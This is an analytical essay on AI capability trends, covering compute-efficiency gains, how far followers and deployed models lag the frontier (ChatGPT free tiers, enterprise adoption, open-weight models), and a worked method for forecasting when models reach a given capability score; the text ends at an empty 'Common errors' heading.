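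Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the end point of the 50-fold fall in the 809-model study, by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what remained to imitate the original. This training used 94 billion tokens, or about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which matches the study's figure. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly six times as much as Flan-UL2, the model at the start of the comparison. Nvidia saved compute because it already had the larger model, but a developer that had to train both would not have saved any.

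Microsoft's high efficiency probably has a related cause, since it trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. Mertens and colleagues count this kind of help as part of a developer's "secret sauce", although a competitor with access to the same outputs could do much the same.

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate. Including them changed the yearly saving only from about 6x to 5x. This is weak evidence that distillation matters little, because companies often don't say whether they used it, and some of the models counted as undistilled may have learned from other models.

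### Wider access while the leaders move on

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better efficiency has an access effect, which lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets each developer get better performance for the money it already spends. A large investor therefore reaches a new capability first, and has moved further ahead by the time a developer with a moderate budget reaches it.

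The delay depends on the gap in compute and on how quickly the follower closes it. If the leader used *R* times the follower's compute, catch-up efficiency is *e* and the follower's compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the follower reaches the leader's current level after

$$t=\frac{\ln R}{\ln(e\,g)}$$

years. The table takes a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute.

| Catch-up efficiency | Fixed compute | Compute growing 4x a year |
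|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 4.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 6x a year | 2.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 16x a year | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 60x a year | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |

Each figure is the time a follower takes to reach one fixed level. If the leader's compute also grows 4x a year and both use the same methods, the follower in the right-hand column stays the same number of years behind. A follower with fixed compute falls further behind every year, even though it keeps reaching levels the leader reached earlier.

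### The argument that models will converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach a more surprising conclusion: even a developer with a fixed budget eventually comes close to the leaders. Their argument concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of text. They use a published scaling law,

$$L=1070\,C^{-0.155}+1.7$$

where *C* is compute and 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute can remove. Each further tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable loss, so the absolute gains keep shrinking.

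A "meek" developer spends $1,000 on each model, which buys about 10^20 FLOP at the start. Better hardware (1.4x a year) and better methods (2.8x a year) multiply its effective compute by 3.9 each year. The leader starts with the same budget and gets the same improvements, but multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. With these values, the gap changes as follows.

| Years after the start | Leader's budget | Meek model's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Gap |
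|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $190 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, although the leader's spending advantage keeps growing. The timing depends heavily on the scaling law's exponent. With an older law's exponent of 0.057, the gap peaks after nine or ten years.

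Whether this counts as convergence depends on the measure. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. On their scale, spending 3.57 times as much each year would add about 5 ECI points a year to the leader's advantage, indefinitely. Both descriptions could be right if small differences in loss correspond to large differences in what a model can do.

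Small differences in accuracy matter more on long tasks. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, 99% accuracy per step gives an 82% chance of success, while 95% gives 36%. *Meek Models* includes a version of this calculation and finds that leaders keep their advantage longer on tasks with more steps. It also acknowledges that its argument that weaker models catch up may fail for models that learn by trial and error or compete against each other, because they are not just learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Much recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from that kind of training.

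The evidence on training budgets is inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues didn't have training costs for enough models, so they used parameter counts as a rough substitute. The gap between small models and the best ones seemed to be constant or growing. For models with 7 billion parameters, their theory predicts that the gap will be largest around 2027, but in the data it was largest in 2023 and 2024.

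### Falling prices

Evidence of convergence is stronger for people who buy access to models than for those who train them. Using a commercial leaderboard, the same researchers compared the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The gap in MMLU-Pro scores shrank quickly.

In their model, buyers catch up faster because efficiency gains let them run models that are both larger and trained on more text. If the price of running a model falls to a tenth, a buyer can afford one with ten times as many parameters. Developers normally train a model that size on about ten times as much text, so training it takes about 100 times the compute. The buyer's gains stop only when they can afford the best model.

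The price evidence has limits too. Part of the narrowing may come from the ceiling on MMLU-Pro scores. The leading developers also sell cheap models, so a cheap model from Google may be nearly as good as Google's best even if no small developer has caught up.

The price of a fixed level of performance has been falling by at least 9x a year, the slowest of the published rates considered in *Meek Models*. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today would cost 11 cents in a year and just over 1 cent in two. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers account for some of this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that the part due to better methods is close to the 2.7x a year for pretraining, but warns that the price estimate rests on two benchmarks and a small set of open models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also reports similar rates for training and use. A price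 per token can mislead, because a reasoning model may write many more tokens to answer the same question.

### If the leading developers slow down

If the leaders stopped enlarging their training runs but kept releasing models, frontier progress would probably slow. It would slow by a lot if the 809-model study is roughly right about compute, and by about half on Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Smaller developers could keep enlarging their own runs and adopting known methods, so the gap should shrink. Their progress would also slow once they had adopted what the leaders already knew, especially if the benefits of new methods only appear in very large runs.

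If the leading developers kept training but stopped releasing their best models, other developers could no longer train on those models' outputs. Distillation could still bring small models closer to the best released model, but it would help much less in matching the unreleased ones. Public charts would show a narrowing gap while the gap with the unreleased models grew.

Users would be the last to notice a slowdown in the best models. Prices could keep falling as chips improved and developers fitted existing capabilities into smaller models, so a firm using a cheap model could still see several years' worth of improvement after the best model stopped getting better.

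A government that restricted large training runs would have the opposite problem, because followers' progress would gradually undermine the limit. *The Closing Window* points out that a compute threshold has to come down as training becomes more efficient. If a dangerous capability needs 10^25 FLOP today, in two years it would need about 10^24 if the requirement falls 3x a year, or about 3 × 10^21 if it falls 60x a year.

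## Which models do people and firms use?

Cheaper and better models help only the people who use them. OpenAI chooses the default model in ChatGPT, a programmer usually picks one by name, and a hospital may keep whatever its supplier installed. The gap between the model in use and the best model therefore differs considerably among consumers, programmers and organisations.

### Consumers

OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1 billion, or roughly one in eight people alive. Most of them presumably don't pay, so the default model for free users is probably among the most widely used AI models. In December 2025 that default was GPT-5.2 Instant, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). It has changed at least four times since then, and the table shows the three most recent changes.

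| Date of change | New free default | Available on paid plans at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5, released in April |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol, out by mid-July |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra as the "Pro" option |

Free users get each new generation within weeks, but only the small model in each family. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that GPT-6 Luna reached the company's work and coding tools on 22 September and began reaching free chat on 8 October. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reported that free users couldn't use Sol, the GPT-5.6 flagship. When GPT-6.2 Sol reached paid chat on 23 November, the announcement didn't mention free users or subscribers to Go, a low-cost plan, according to Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026).

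The difference between the tiers can be large. GPT-5.5 Instant, the free default, scored 143.6 on the ECI, about 15 points below GPT-5.5. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score by April 2025, so Instant was at least a year behind the frontier when it came out. About nine in ten of the models in Epoch AI's table from January to mid-August 2026 scored higher than Instant.

Paying users would have raised the average only a little. If one in five ChatGPT users had been on GPT-5.5 in May, which is a generous assumption, and the rest on Instant, the average score across users would have been 146.6. That is nearly 13 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model at the time, or about eleven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The median tested model from 2026 scored 152.1, so the typical ChatGPT user was probably using a weaker model than the typical new one in Epoch AI's table, despite using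 a leading developer's product.

The gap may have narrowed in August, when Luna became the default model for free users. OpenAI tested the models on medical, legal and financial questions and counted the answers that contained at least one factual error. Luna gave about 62% fewer such answers than GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol gave about 68% fewer. By this measure free users got most of the improvement, but the test was internal and measured only factual accuracy. Luna could be much further behind Sol on long or difficult tasks.

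The Decoder complained in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* that free users no longer had access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI objected that Luna was better than the previous default, so the free service had only improved. Both statements can be true, because The Decoder compared the free service with OpenAI's best models, while OpenAI compared it with what free users had before.

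Google made a similar change in October. Engadget's *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9* reported that Google planned to give free users only Flash-Lite, the cheapest Gemini model. Digital Trends' *Gemini’s free tier now forces users into automatic model selection* reported that free users could still reach the other models when the change arrived, but only through an Auto setting. Auto answers most prompts with Flash-Lite but can send harder ones to Flash or Pro, and anyone who turns it off always gets Flash-Lite. The model a free user typically gets therefore depends on how often Auto sends prompts to Flash or Pro, which outsiders can't see.

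Even paying customers may have to wait for a company's best model. When Google announced these changes, only governments and trusted partners could use Gemini 4 Argon. Google planned to offer it later to Ultra subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month.

### Defaults and settings

Few people change the model or setting they are given. In August 2025, just after GPT-5 introduced automatic switching between models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used reasoning models on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, it had risen from 7% to 24%, though they had already been paying for access to these models before GPT-5. Willison (2025) remarked on how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o.

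The 7% share for free users may not have lasted. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free and Go users to a reasoning model, though they could still select one for each question. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer figure. The measure also became less informative in August 2026, when Plus subscribers got a single model for both quick answers and long reasoning, with a slider for effort. A subscriber can now use a leading model at low effort and get a much weaker answer than it could give.

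How much people use models' reasoning also varies widely. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures this by the number of tokens models produce while reasoning. On the Plus plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much reasoning as the median user, and almost three times as much per message. OpenAI employees average 15 times as much as the typical Plus user. Among active ChatGPT Enterprise users, 14% had never used reasoning.

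OpenAI calls the difference between what the tools can do and what people do with them a "capability overhang". It had a commercial reason to stress this difference, because the same document offers governments partnerships to increase use. Low use of reasoning also isn't always a loss, since reasoning adds little to tasks such as correcting a short email. The figures are good evidence that people with the same subscription use very different amounts of computation, but weak evidence that the median user would benefit from using more.

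Reasoning use doesn't follow national wealth closely. OpenAI found the highest average use in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam. It suggests this is partly because $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who subscribe there may be unusually keen users.

### Retirement of old models

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone at once. When GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as ChatGPT's default, paying users could keep the older model for three more months, according to NDTV's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT a smarter sharper default model free for everyone*. Mondo's *ChatGPT dobio novi AI model* reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, less than six months after its release and eleven weeks after its successor, GPT-6 Sol, reached paying users.

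This limits how old a ChatGPT user's model can be. Even people who never change their settings get a new model every few months, so ChatGPT's average score should rise in steps, at roughly the pace of OpenAI's small models. If the gap between those models and the flagships stays constant, the headline growth rate also describes the models that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a user's own computer, so the user can keep running it for as long as the computer works.

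### Programmers and software companies

Programmers who build on AI models usually choose a specific model and pay per token, so billing records show which models they use. OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many developers through one connection, has published part of its records. *State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenRouter and its investor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. Both firms have a commercial interest in showing that customers use many models, because OpenRouter's service would have little purpose if everyone used the same one.

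The study divides models into small (under 15 billion parameters), medium (15 to 70 billion) and large (70 billion or more). Use of medium models grew a lot, while small models' share fell. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article from the open-source AI company Mozilla.ai, questions the finding about small models. They are designed to run efficiently, so many people can run them on their own machines, and OpenRouter has no record of that use.

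OpenRouter's data excludes customers who buy access elsewhere, such as a bank that buys directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud, so the leading closed models may have a larger share of all traffic than of OpenRouter's. People who want to switch models frequently also have more reason to use OpenRouter, so its users probably move to new releases faster than programmers in general do, though the data doesn't show how much faster.

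A model's share of tokens can also differ from its share of spending. If a model that costs $0.20 per million tokens handles 80% of the tokens and a $10 model handles the rest, the expensive model accounts for 93% of spending. Programmers often have good reason to use both, for example by sending thousands of simple sorting tasks to the cheap model and difficult code to the expensive one.

OpenAI often gives professional users new models first. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in its work and coding tools, and in its programming interface, six days before it added GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary paid chat. But users with early access may not switch. When OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol to Codex, its coding agent, in September, the desktop version kept any model that a user had selected by hand. GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later and GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November. If Codex handled those releases the same way,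 a programmer who selected GPT-6 Sol in September and never changed the setting was two versions behind after eight weeks.

Download counts for open-weight models don't measure how much the models are used. A hosting company can download a model once and use it to answer ten million requests. An automated software test may download a small, years-old model every time it runs, perhaps thousands of times a month, and discard the output. Small models are also quicker to download, and old ones are built into more existing programs, so small and old models could dominate a download ranking even if newer, larger ones handle most requests. Download counts also don't show when people stop using a model, since deleting a file leaves no public record.

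### Firms and other organisations

In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The median American firm therefore has no AI system, so there is no lag to measure. If the share keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of firms will be using AI in early 2031. If the odds that a firm uses AI keep growing at a constant rate, as they often do when a technology spreads, half will be using it in late 2029. Two survey results are too few to tell which path adoption is following.

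A count of firms gives a small business the same weight as a large one, so its results can differ greatly from those of a survey of big companies. McKinsey, a consulting firm, reported in August 2026 that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Large firms seem to be adopting agents quickly, but neither survey shows which models they use or how old those models are.

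The gap between heavy and ordinary business users appears to be growing very fast. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, "frontier firms" produced 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers by this measure each month, and defines frontier firms as the top 10% and typical firms as those between the 45th and 55th percentiles (*How enterprises put AI to work*).

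Much of the increase could come from agents, which write far more text than chatbots. By June, Codex produced 64% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output at OpenAI's enterprise customers. Suppose a chat answer takes 500 tokens and an agent's task takes 25,000. A firm that gives 1% of its tasks to agents then averages 745 tokens a task, while one that gives them 20% averages 5,400, about seven times as many, even if employees at both firms have equally good models and complete the same number of tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that agents raise token counts. Its ranking also automatically places early adopters of agents in the top group, so the 8.3 is a poor measure of how much better their systems are.

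Organisations can end up using older models for more reasons than consumers can. On ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, administrators control access to some new models. OpenAI told workspace owners in its release notes how to turn on GPT-6.1 Sol for their staff, and an owner who does nothing may leave everyone on an older model. A firm that builds its own software around a model has to test a replacement before switching, because a better model may format its answers differently and break the program. Other firms buy accounting or customer-service software with AI built in and may not know which model it uses.

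Regulated products can stay the same for years. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes the software in a cleared medical device may need a new clearance from the regulator. A hospital can therefore keep using a scan-reading program that has barely changed since it was cleared. Such a program usually does one narrow job, and its age doesn't translate into ECI points. The same is true of the recommender systems that use much of the computing power outside the leading developers.

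### Three distances in one example

A hypothetical market shows how much the answers can differ. The best model scores 160, and the top score rises by 14 points a year. Companies released ten models this year, scoring 160, 158, 156, 154, 152, 150, 148, 146, 144 and 140.

Of every 100 people who use AI, 80 use a free service that runs the model scoring 144, 15 pay for the model scoring 158, and 5 have the best model. A person on the middle plan uses ten times as many tokens as a free user, and a person on the top plan uses fifty times as many.

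There are also 100 firms with AI systems. Of these, 25 subscribe to a service that runs the model scoring 158, and 20 use last year's model, which scores 146. Another 35 built their software on the best model from two years ago, which scores 132, and the other 20 use an older model that scores 118.

| What is counted | Score | Points behind the best | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median model released this year | 151 | 9 | 8 months |
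| Average, counting each user once | 146.9 | 13.1 | 11 months |
| Average, counting each token once | 156.7 | 3.3 | 3 months |
| Median firm that has an AI system | 132 | 28 | 24 months |

The two usage-weighted averages describe the same 100 people but differ because the 5 people with the best model produce just over half of the tokens. Counting tokens shows how much AI work is done at nearly the best available level, while counting users shows what an ordinary person experiences.

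A year later, suppose the best model scores 174 and every subscription service has replaced its models with ones that score 14 points higher. The average user is still 13.1 points behind the best model. The median firm is now 42 points behind, still at 132, because the firms in the middle haven't replaced their models. If ten of the firms at 132 then switch to the subscription service, the median jumps to 146. Tracking only the median firm would hide the improvement at the 25 firms that already subscribed, and then exaggerate the effect of ten firms switching.

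The claim that most deployed systems lag behind the frontier is therefore right for consumers if we count people. In May 2026, ChatGPT users on the free default were at least a year behind. Plus subscribers who chose GPT-5.5 and used its reasoning were almost at the frontier, although the usage figures suggest that many subscribers use little reasoning. The claim is probably wrong for much professional use if we count tokens, because coding agents produce so many of them and their users often get new models first. OpenRouter's data come closest to testing this, but they omit too many large customers to settle it.

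A long lag is plausible in organisations where someone has to approve or test a replacement model. It is unknown whether the median lag is six months or three years, because the main surveys record whether a firm uses AI but rarely which version it runs. The Census Bureau could get a first estimate by adding a survey question about when the firm last changed the model behind its main AI system. AI companies already have the data for consumers. OpenAI and Google could publish the share of prompts that go to each model, and Epoch AI could score the small free models as promptly as the flagships.

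## How should a forecaster break a headline trend into parts?

A forecaster should start with the event to be predicted, because it determines which models matter. An amateur hacker, a regulator and a hospital depend on different models, so a forecast about each needs its own adjustments to the headline trend.

| Question | Models that matter | Main adjustment to the frontier trend |
|---|---|---|
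| When will a dangerous capability, or automated AI research, first exist? | The best model anywhere, including unreleased ones | Subtract the time companies hold models before release |
| When could people with few resources misuse it? | The best open-weight or cheap model | Add a lag |
| How many models will pass a legal threshold? | All training runs | Add the spread of sizes and the law's counting rules |
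| When will productivity or jobs change? | Systems in use | Add adoption and replacement |

The general index may be the wrong measure for forecasting when a capability first appears. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, scaled to match the general index. A model can score 160 in mathematics and only 155 overall. For a question about hacking, a forecaster should use the cybersecurity score, which includes many tests that the general index leaves out.

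For misuse, access matters as much as ability. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 around 10 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, but Fable has strong safeguards and organisations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. A criminal with little money probably can't get full use of any of these models. Open-weight models matter more for this kind of misuse because someone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

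For legal thresholds, a forecaster needs to forecast a number of models instead of a date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a law can set its threshold in FLOP or in users. The first requires a forecast of training runs, and the second a forecast of usage. The report also advises lawmakers to keep a way of changing the number, or even the measure. The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. It also cites EU guidelines that treat a modified model as new if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

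Forecasts of productivity and jobs can go wrong if they rely on the best model's capabilities, even when firms have access to that model. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks and Fable 5.2 for the hardest projects, according to thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Fable 5.2 also scored slightly lower than earlier Claude models on two medical tests, with 60% compared to 62% on HealthBench and 64% compared to 68% on PhysicianBench. Anthropic attributed the PhysicianBench drop to noise, but a hospital still can't assume that a model with a higher general score is better at medicine.

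### How published forecasts resolve

Public forecasting questions often concern only the best model, because a single published number can settle them. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* resolves to the highest score Epoch AI reports by 31 December. Unreleased models don't count, and neither do models released too late for Epoch AI to score by then. If Epoch AI changes the scale, the person who settles the market may adjust the result. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, has likewise asked about the best time horizon.

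In spring 2026, Manifold traders put a 28% chance on an ECI score between 170 and 175 and a 26% chance on one between 175 and 180, with a median of about 174. Epoch AI's September trend line gives 169.9 for the same date. The traders have been closer so far, since thezvi reports a score of 173.4 for Fable 5.2, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. But anyone who uses these odds in an argument about jobs still has to estimate how long firms will take to install such models.

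### Leading companies first, or slow adoption?

People who agree about the frontier trend can still disagree about which models will affect the world first. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects depend on adoption, which is only as fast as organisations can change. Their best historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their factories around electric power, which took decades.

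Narayanan and Kapoor also stress how slowly AI spreads where mistakes are dangerous. A commercial program for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. McKinsey's survey fits their argument fairly well, because large companies' use of AI agents grew while the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed flat.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, starts with what happens inside the leading companies. AI can speed up AI research as soon as the few thousand people who build it start using it, and they don't need approval from a regulator or a purchasing department. The group's main milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

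The simplest version of its forecast uses the factor *u* by which AI speeds up programming at these companies. It assumes that the extra speed, *u* − 1, doubles every *d* months. The time until *u* reaches a target *u\** is then

$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}$$

where *u₀* is the speed-up today. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put today's speed-up at 2x in mid-2026, the doubling time at 5 months and the target at 20x. That gives 21 months, or roughly spring 2028.

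The starting value is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4x in April 2026, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. A METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The same calculation gives 33 months if it starts from 1.2x, and less than 10 months if it starts from 4x with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The group also assumes that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates leave out delays caused by governments.

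The main question is whether fast progress inside one company would speed up adoption everywhere else. A firm would need much less reorganisation to adopt an AI that could learn its procedures the way a new employee does. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that developers need experience from real use to make a system reliable, as self-driving cars have shown.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case on productivity and jobs over the next two or three years, because firms still have to buy, test and install the systems they will be using by then. Their argument is much less relevant to when AI research is first automated, since that doesn't require wide adoption. Over longer periods, a lot depends on whether faster internal research speeds up progress at the frontier.

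The public ECI scores showed little sign of that up to September 2026. Fable 5.2 is the first possible sign. Its score is 5.4 points above the line Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models, while none of the 13 records in that fit was more than 1.7 points above the line. One model isn't enough to establish a change of pace, but the next two or three records should help show whether this was a one-off jump.

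### The steps

1. Name the population, the measure and the edition of the data.
2. Fit the record series and the median separately.
3. Split the models by developer, size and price.
4. Add a range of lags instead of a single number.
5. Add adoption, if the question is about use.
6. Try the same method on past data.
7. Report a separate date for each layer.

The edition matters because Epoch AI re-estimates every score when new results arrive. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in the May 2026 data and 152.6 in September's. The model hadn't changed, but its score fell by the equivalent of more than two months of frontier progress.

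Fitting a separate trend to the median changes the forecast moderately. The median tested model scored 152.1 in the first part of 2026, 11.5 points more than a year earlier. At that pace, the median would reach 175 in spring 2028. If it rose at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year, it would reach 175 in December 2027.

Splitting the models makes a bigger difference. The table uses scores from Epoch AI's September edition.

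| Series | Earlier model | Later model | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, largest in the family | GPT-5, August 2025: 150.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026: 161.1 | 12.0 |
| OpenAI, smallest in the family | GPT-5 nano, August 2025: 141.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026: 156.2 | 16.4 |
| Google, Flash models | Gemini 2.5 Flash, September 2025: 143.4 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026: 157.1 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek, leading model | DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025: 142.0 | V4 Pro update, August 2026: 155.2 | 10.9 |
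| Mistral, Medium models | Medium 3, May 2025: 135.3 | Medium 3.5, April 2026: 142.5 | 7.4 |

The smaller models from OpenAI and Google improved faster than OpenAI's flagship, although a product name doesn't guarantee the same size or price each year. Luna, for example, may be much larger than GPT-5 nano was. The pattern also varies within one company. Google's cheaper Flash-Lite model scored 145.2 in both March and July 2026.

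Price matters most for work that firms do in bulk. On business strategy and operations tasks, Claude Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.03, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Fable 5 scored 12 points higher on the testing company's index for this kind of work. A firm might pay Fable 5's higher price to plan an acquisition, but few would pay it to sort customer emails.

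The lag between closed and open-weight models varies, so a range describes it better than a single number. On 15 July 2026, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's table was GLM-5.2, and nearly eight months had passed since a closed model first beat its score. Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K3 the next day, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. These figures and those for earlier open-weight models suggest a range of about 3.5 to 8 months.

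The lag for free ChatGPT users changed even more. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, its score was about 13 months behind the frontier. Luna, which replaced it in August, was about six months behind. (Epoch AI may have let Luna reason for longer than free users can, in which case the real lag is longer.)

When the question is about use, the share of firms with a system at a given level depends on both adoption and delay:

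$$U(t)=a(t)\times P(\text{delay}\le t-T)$$

Here *T* is the date the best model reaches the level, and *a(t)* is the share of firms that use AI at all by date *t*. The last term is the share of those firms whose delay behind the best model is no longer than the time since *T*.

A forecaster can test this method on past data. In August 2025, fitting a line to the six reasoning-model records up to GPT-5 would have given a slope of 14 points a year. That line predicts a best score of 164.3 for August 2026, when the actual best was 162.5. With a four-month lag, it predicts 159.6 for open-weight models, when Kimi K3 scored 157.3. Both forecasts were good, only about two points too high, but by November 2026 the same line was more than five points too low.

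The same method fails badly when the pace of progress changes. In September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, a line through the five records since GPT-4 rose only 2.3 points a year. Extended to September 2025, that line gives 131, almost 19 points below GPT-5's score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024, so switching measures would have only partly protected a forecaster. Both tests are slightly too easy, because they use scores that Epoch AI has since re-estimated.

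A successful test of a forecast may not cover every step. When Epoch AI tested its forecast of models above compute thresholds, it extended the past trend in training compute directly. The real forecast builds that trend from separate inputs, so the test supports the general approach but can't show that those inputs are right.

### A worked forecast: when will models reach 175?

Suppose a forecaster in September 2026 wants to know when models will reach an ECI of 175. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, which Epoch AI has published as both 166 and 167. From 167, the frontier needs 8 more points, which takes about 7 months at 14 points a year. The best open-weight model reaches the same score 4 months later, at 11 months. A firm that builds its software on open-weight models and takes another 12 months to test and install one is using a model at that level after 23 months. The 12-month delay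 is an assumption, because nobody has measured it well.

The next table varies one input at a time. All the results are months after September 2026.

| Assumption | Best released model | Best open-weight model | Installed at the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year, 4-month lag, 12-month delay | 7 | 11 | 23 |
| Frontier gains 10 points a year | 10 | 14 | 26 |
| Frontier gains 18 points a year | 5 | 9 | 21 |
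| Open-weight lag of 8 months | 7 | 15 | 27 |
| Installation delay of 6 months | 7 | 11 | 17 |
| Installation delay of 36 months | 7 | 11 | 47 |

The slope and the open-weight lag each move the open-weight date by four or five months. The installation delay moves the firm's date by 30 months, so a forecaster interested in that firm would learn more by asking its software supplier than by refining the frontier trend.

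The slope matters more the farther away the target is. Each extra point widens the gap between the slow and fast scenarios by about half a month. The target would have to be 56 points away, or four years of progress at the current pace, before the slope mattered as much as the installation delay.

Adding up the worst cases would exaggerate the uncertainty. If the errors are independent, their variances add. With standard deviations of 2 months for the frontier date, 2 for the open-weight lag and 9 for the installation delay, the total standard deviation is √(4 + 4 + 81), or about 9.4 months. That is barely more than the 9 months from the installation delay alone. The errors may not be independent, since a slowdown at the frontier would probably shorten the open-weight lag too.

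The inputs that matter most also change over time in Epoch AI's count of models above 10^26 FLOP. At first, the count depends heavily on how many developers train models with close to the compute of the largest run. By 2030 this hardly matters, because the frontier is far above 10^26 FLOP and most models over that threshold are well below the frontier.

By late November 2026, this forecast needs a new starting point, Fable 5.2's score of 173.4. That leaves 1.6 points to gain, which takes less than six weeks at 14 points a year. The newer score moves the frontier date from the start of April 2027 to late December 2026, about as much as a large change in slope would have.

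A forecast that starts from the latest record assumes that the frontier will keep its full 5.4-point lead over the trend line. If Fable 5.2 was a lucky result or a one-off jump and later models return to the line, the frontier would reach 175 in mid-May 2027. That date is probably too late, because the record can't go down and a single model scoring 1.6 points higher would be enough. Gemini 4 Carbon was also above the line, which makes pure luck less likely. A reasonable compromise is to assume that half of the lead lasts, which gives early March 2027.

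| Layer | Central date for 175 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Best model inside a company | December 2026 | September 2026 to February 2027 |
| Best released model | March 2027 | December 2026 to May 2027 |
| Best open-weight model | July 2027 | June to November 2027 |
| ChatGPT's free default | December 2027 | September 2027 to April 2028 |
| Open-weight model installed at the firm | July 2028 | January 2028 to July 2030 |

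The top row assumes that companies finish a model three months before they release it. Each range in the last three rows varies only that row's delay and keeps the earlier dates fixed. The July date for open-weight models uses Epoch AI's lenient rule for near-ties. The stricter six-month average would move it to September.

The adoption formula turns these dates into a share of firms. March 2029 is two years after the central date for the best released model to score 175. By then, 38% of American firms would use AI if the US Census Bureau's adoption figures continued in a straight line, or about 43% if the odds of adoption grew at a constant rate. If half of those firms run a system less than two years behind the best, 19% to 22% of all firms have one that scores 175. If a quarter do, the share is about 10%. How quickly firms replace their systems matters more here than the choice of adoption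 curve, and it is the input with the least evidence.

### Common errors

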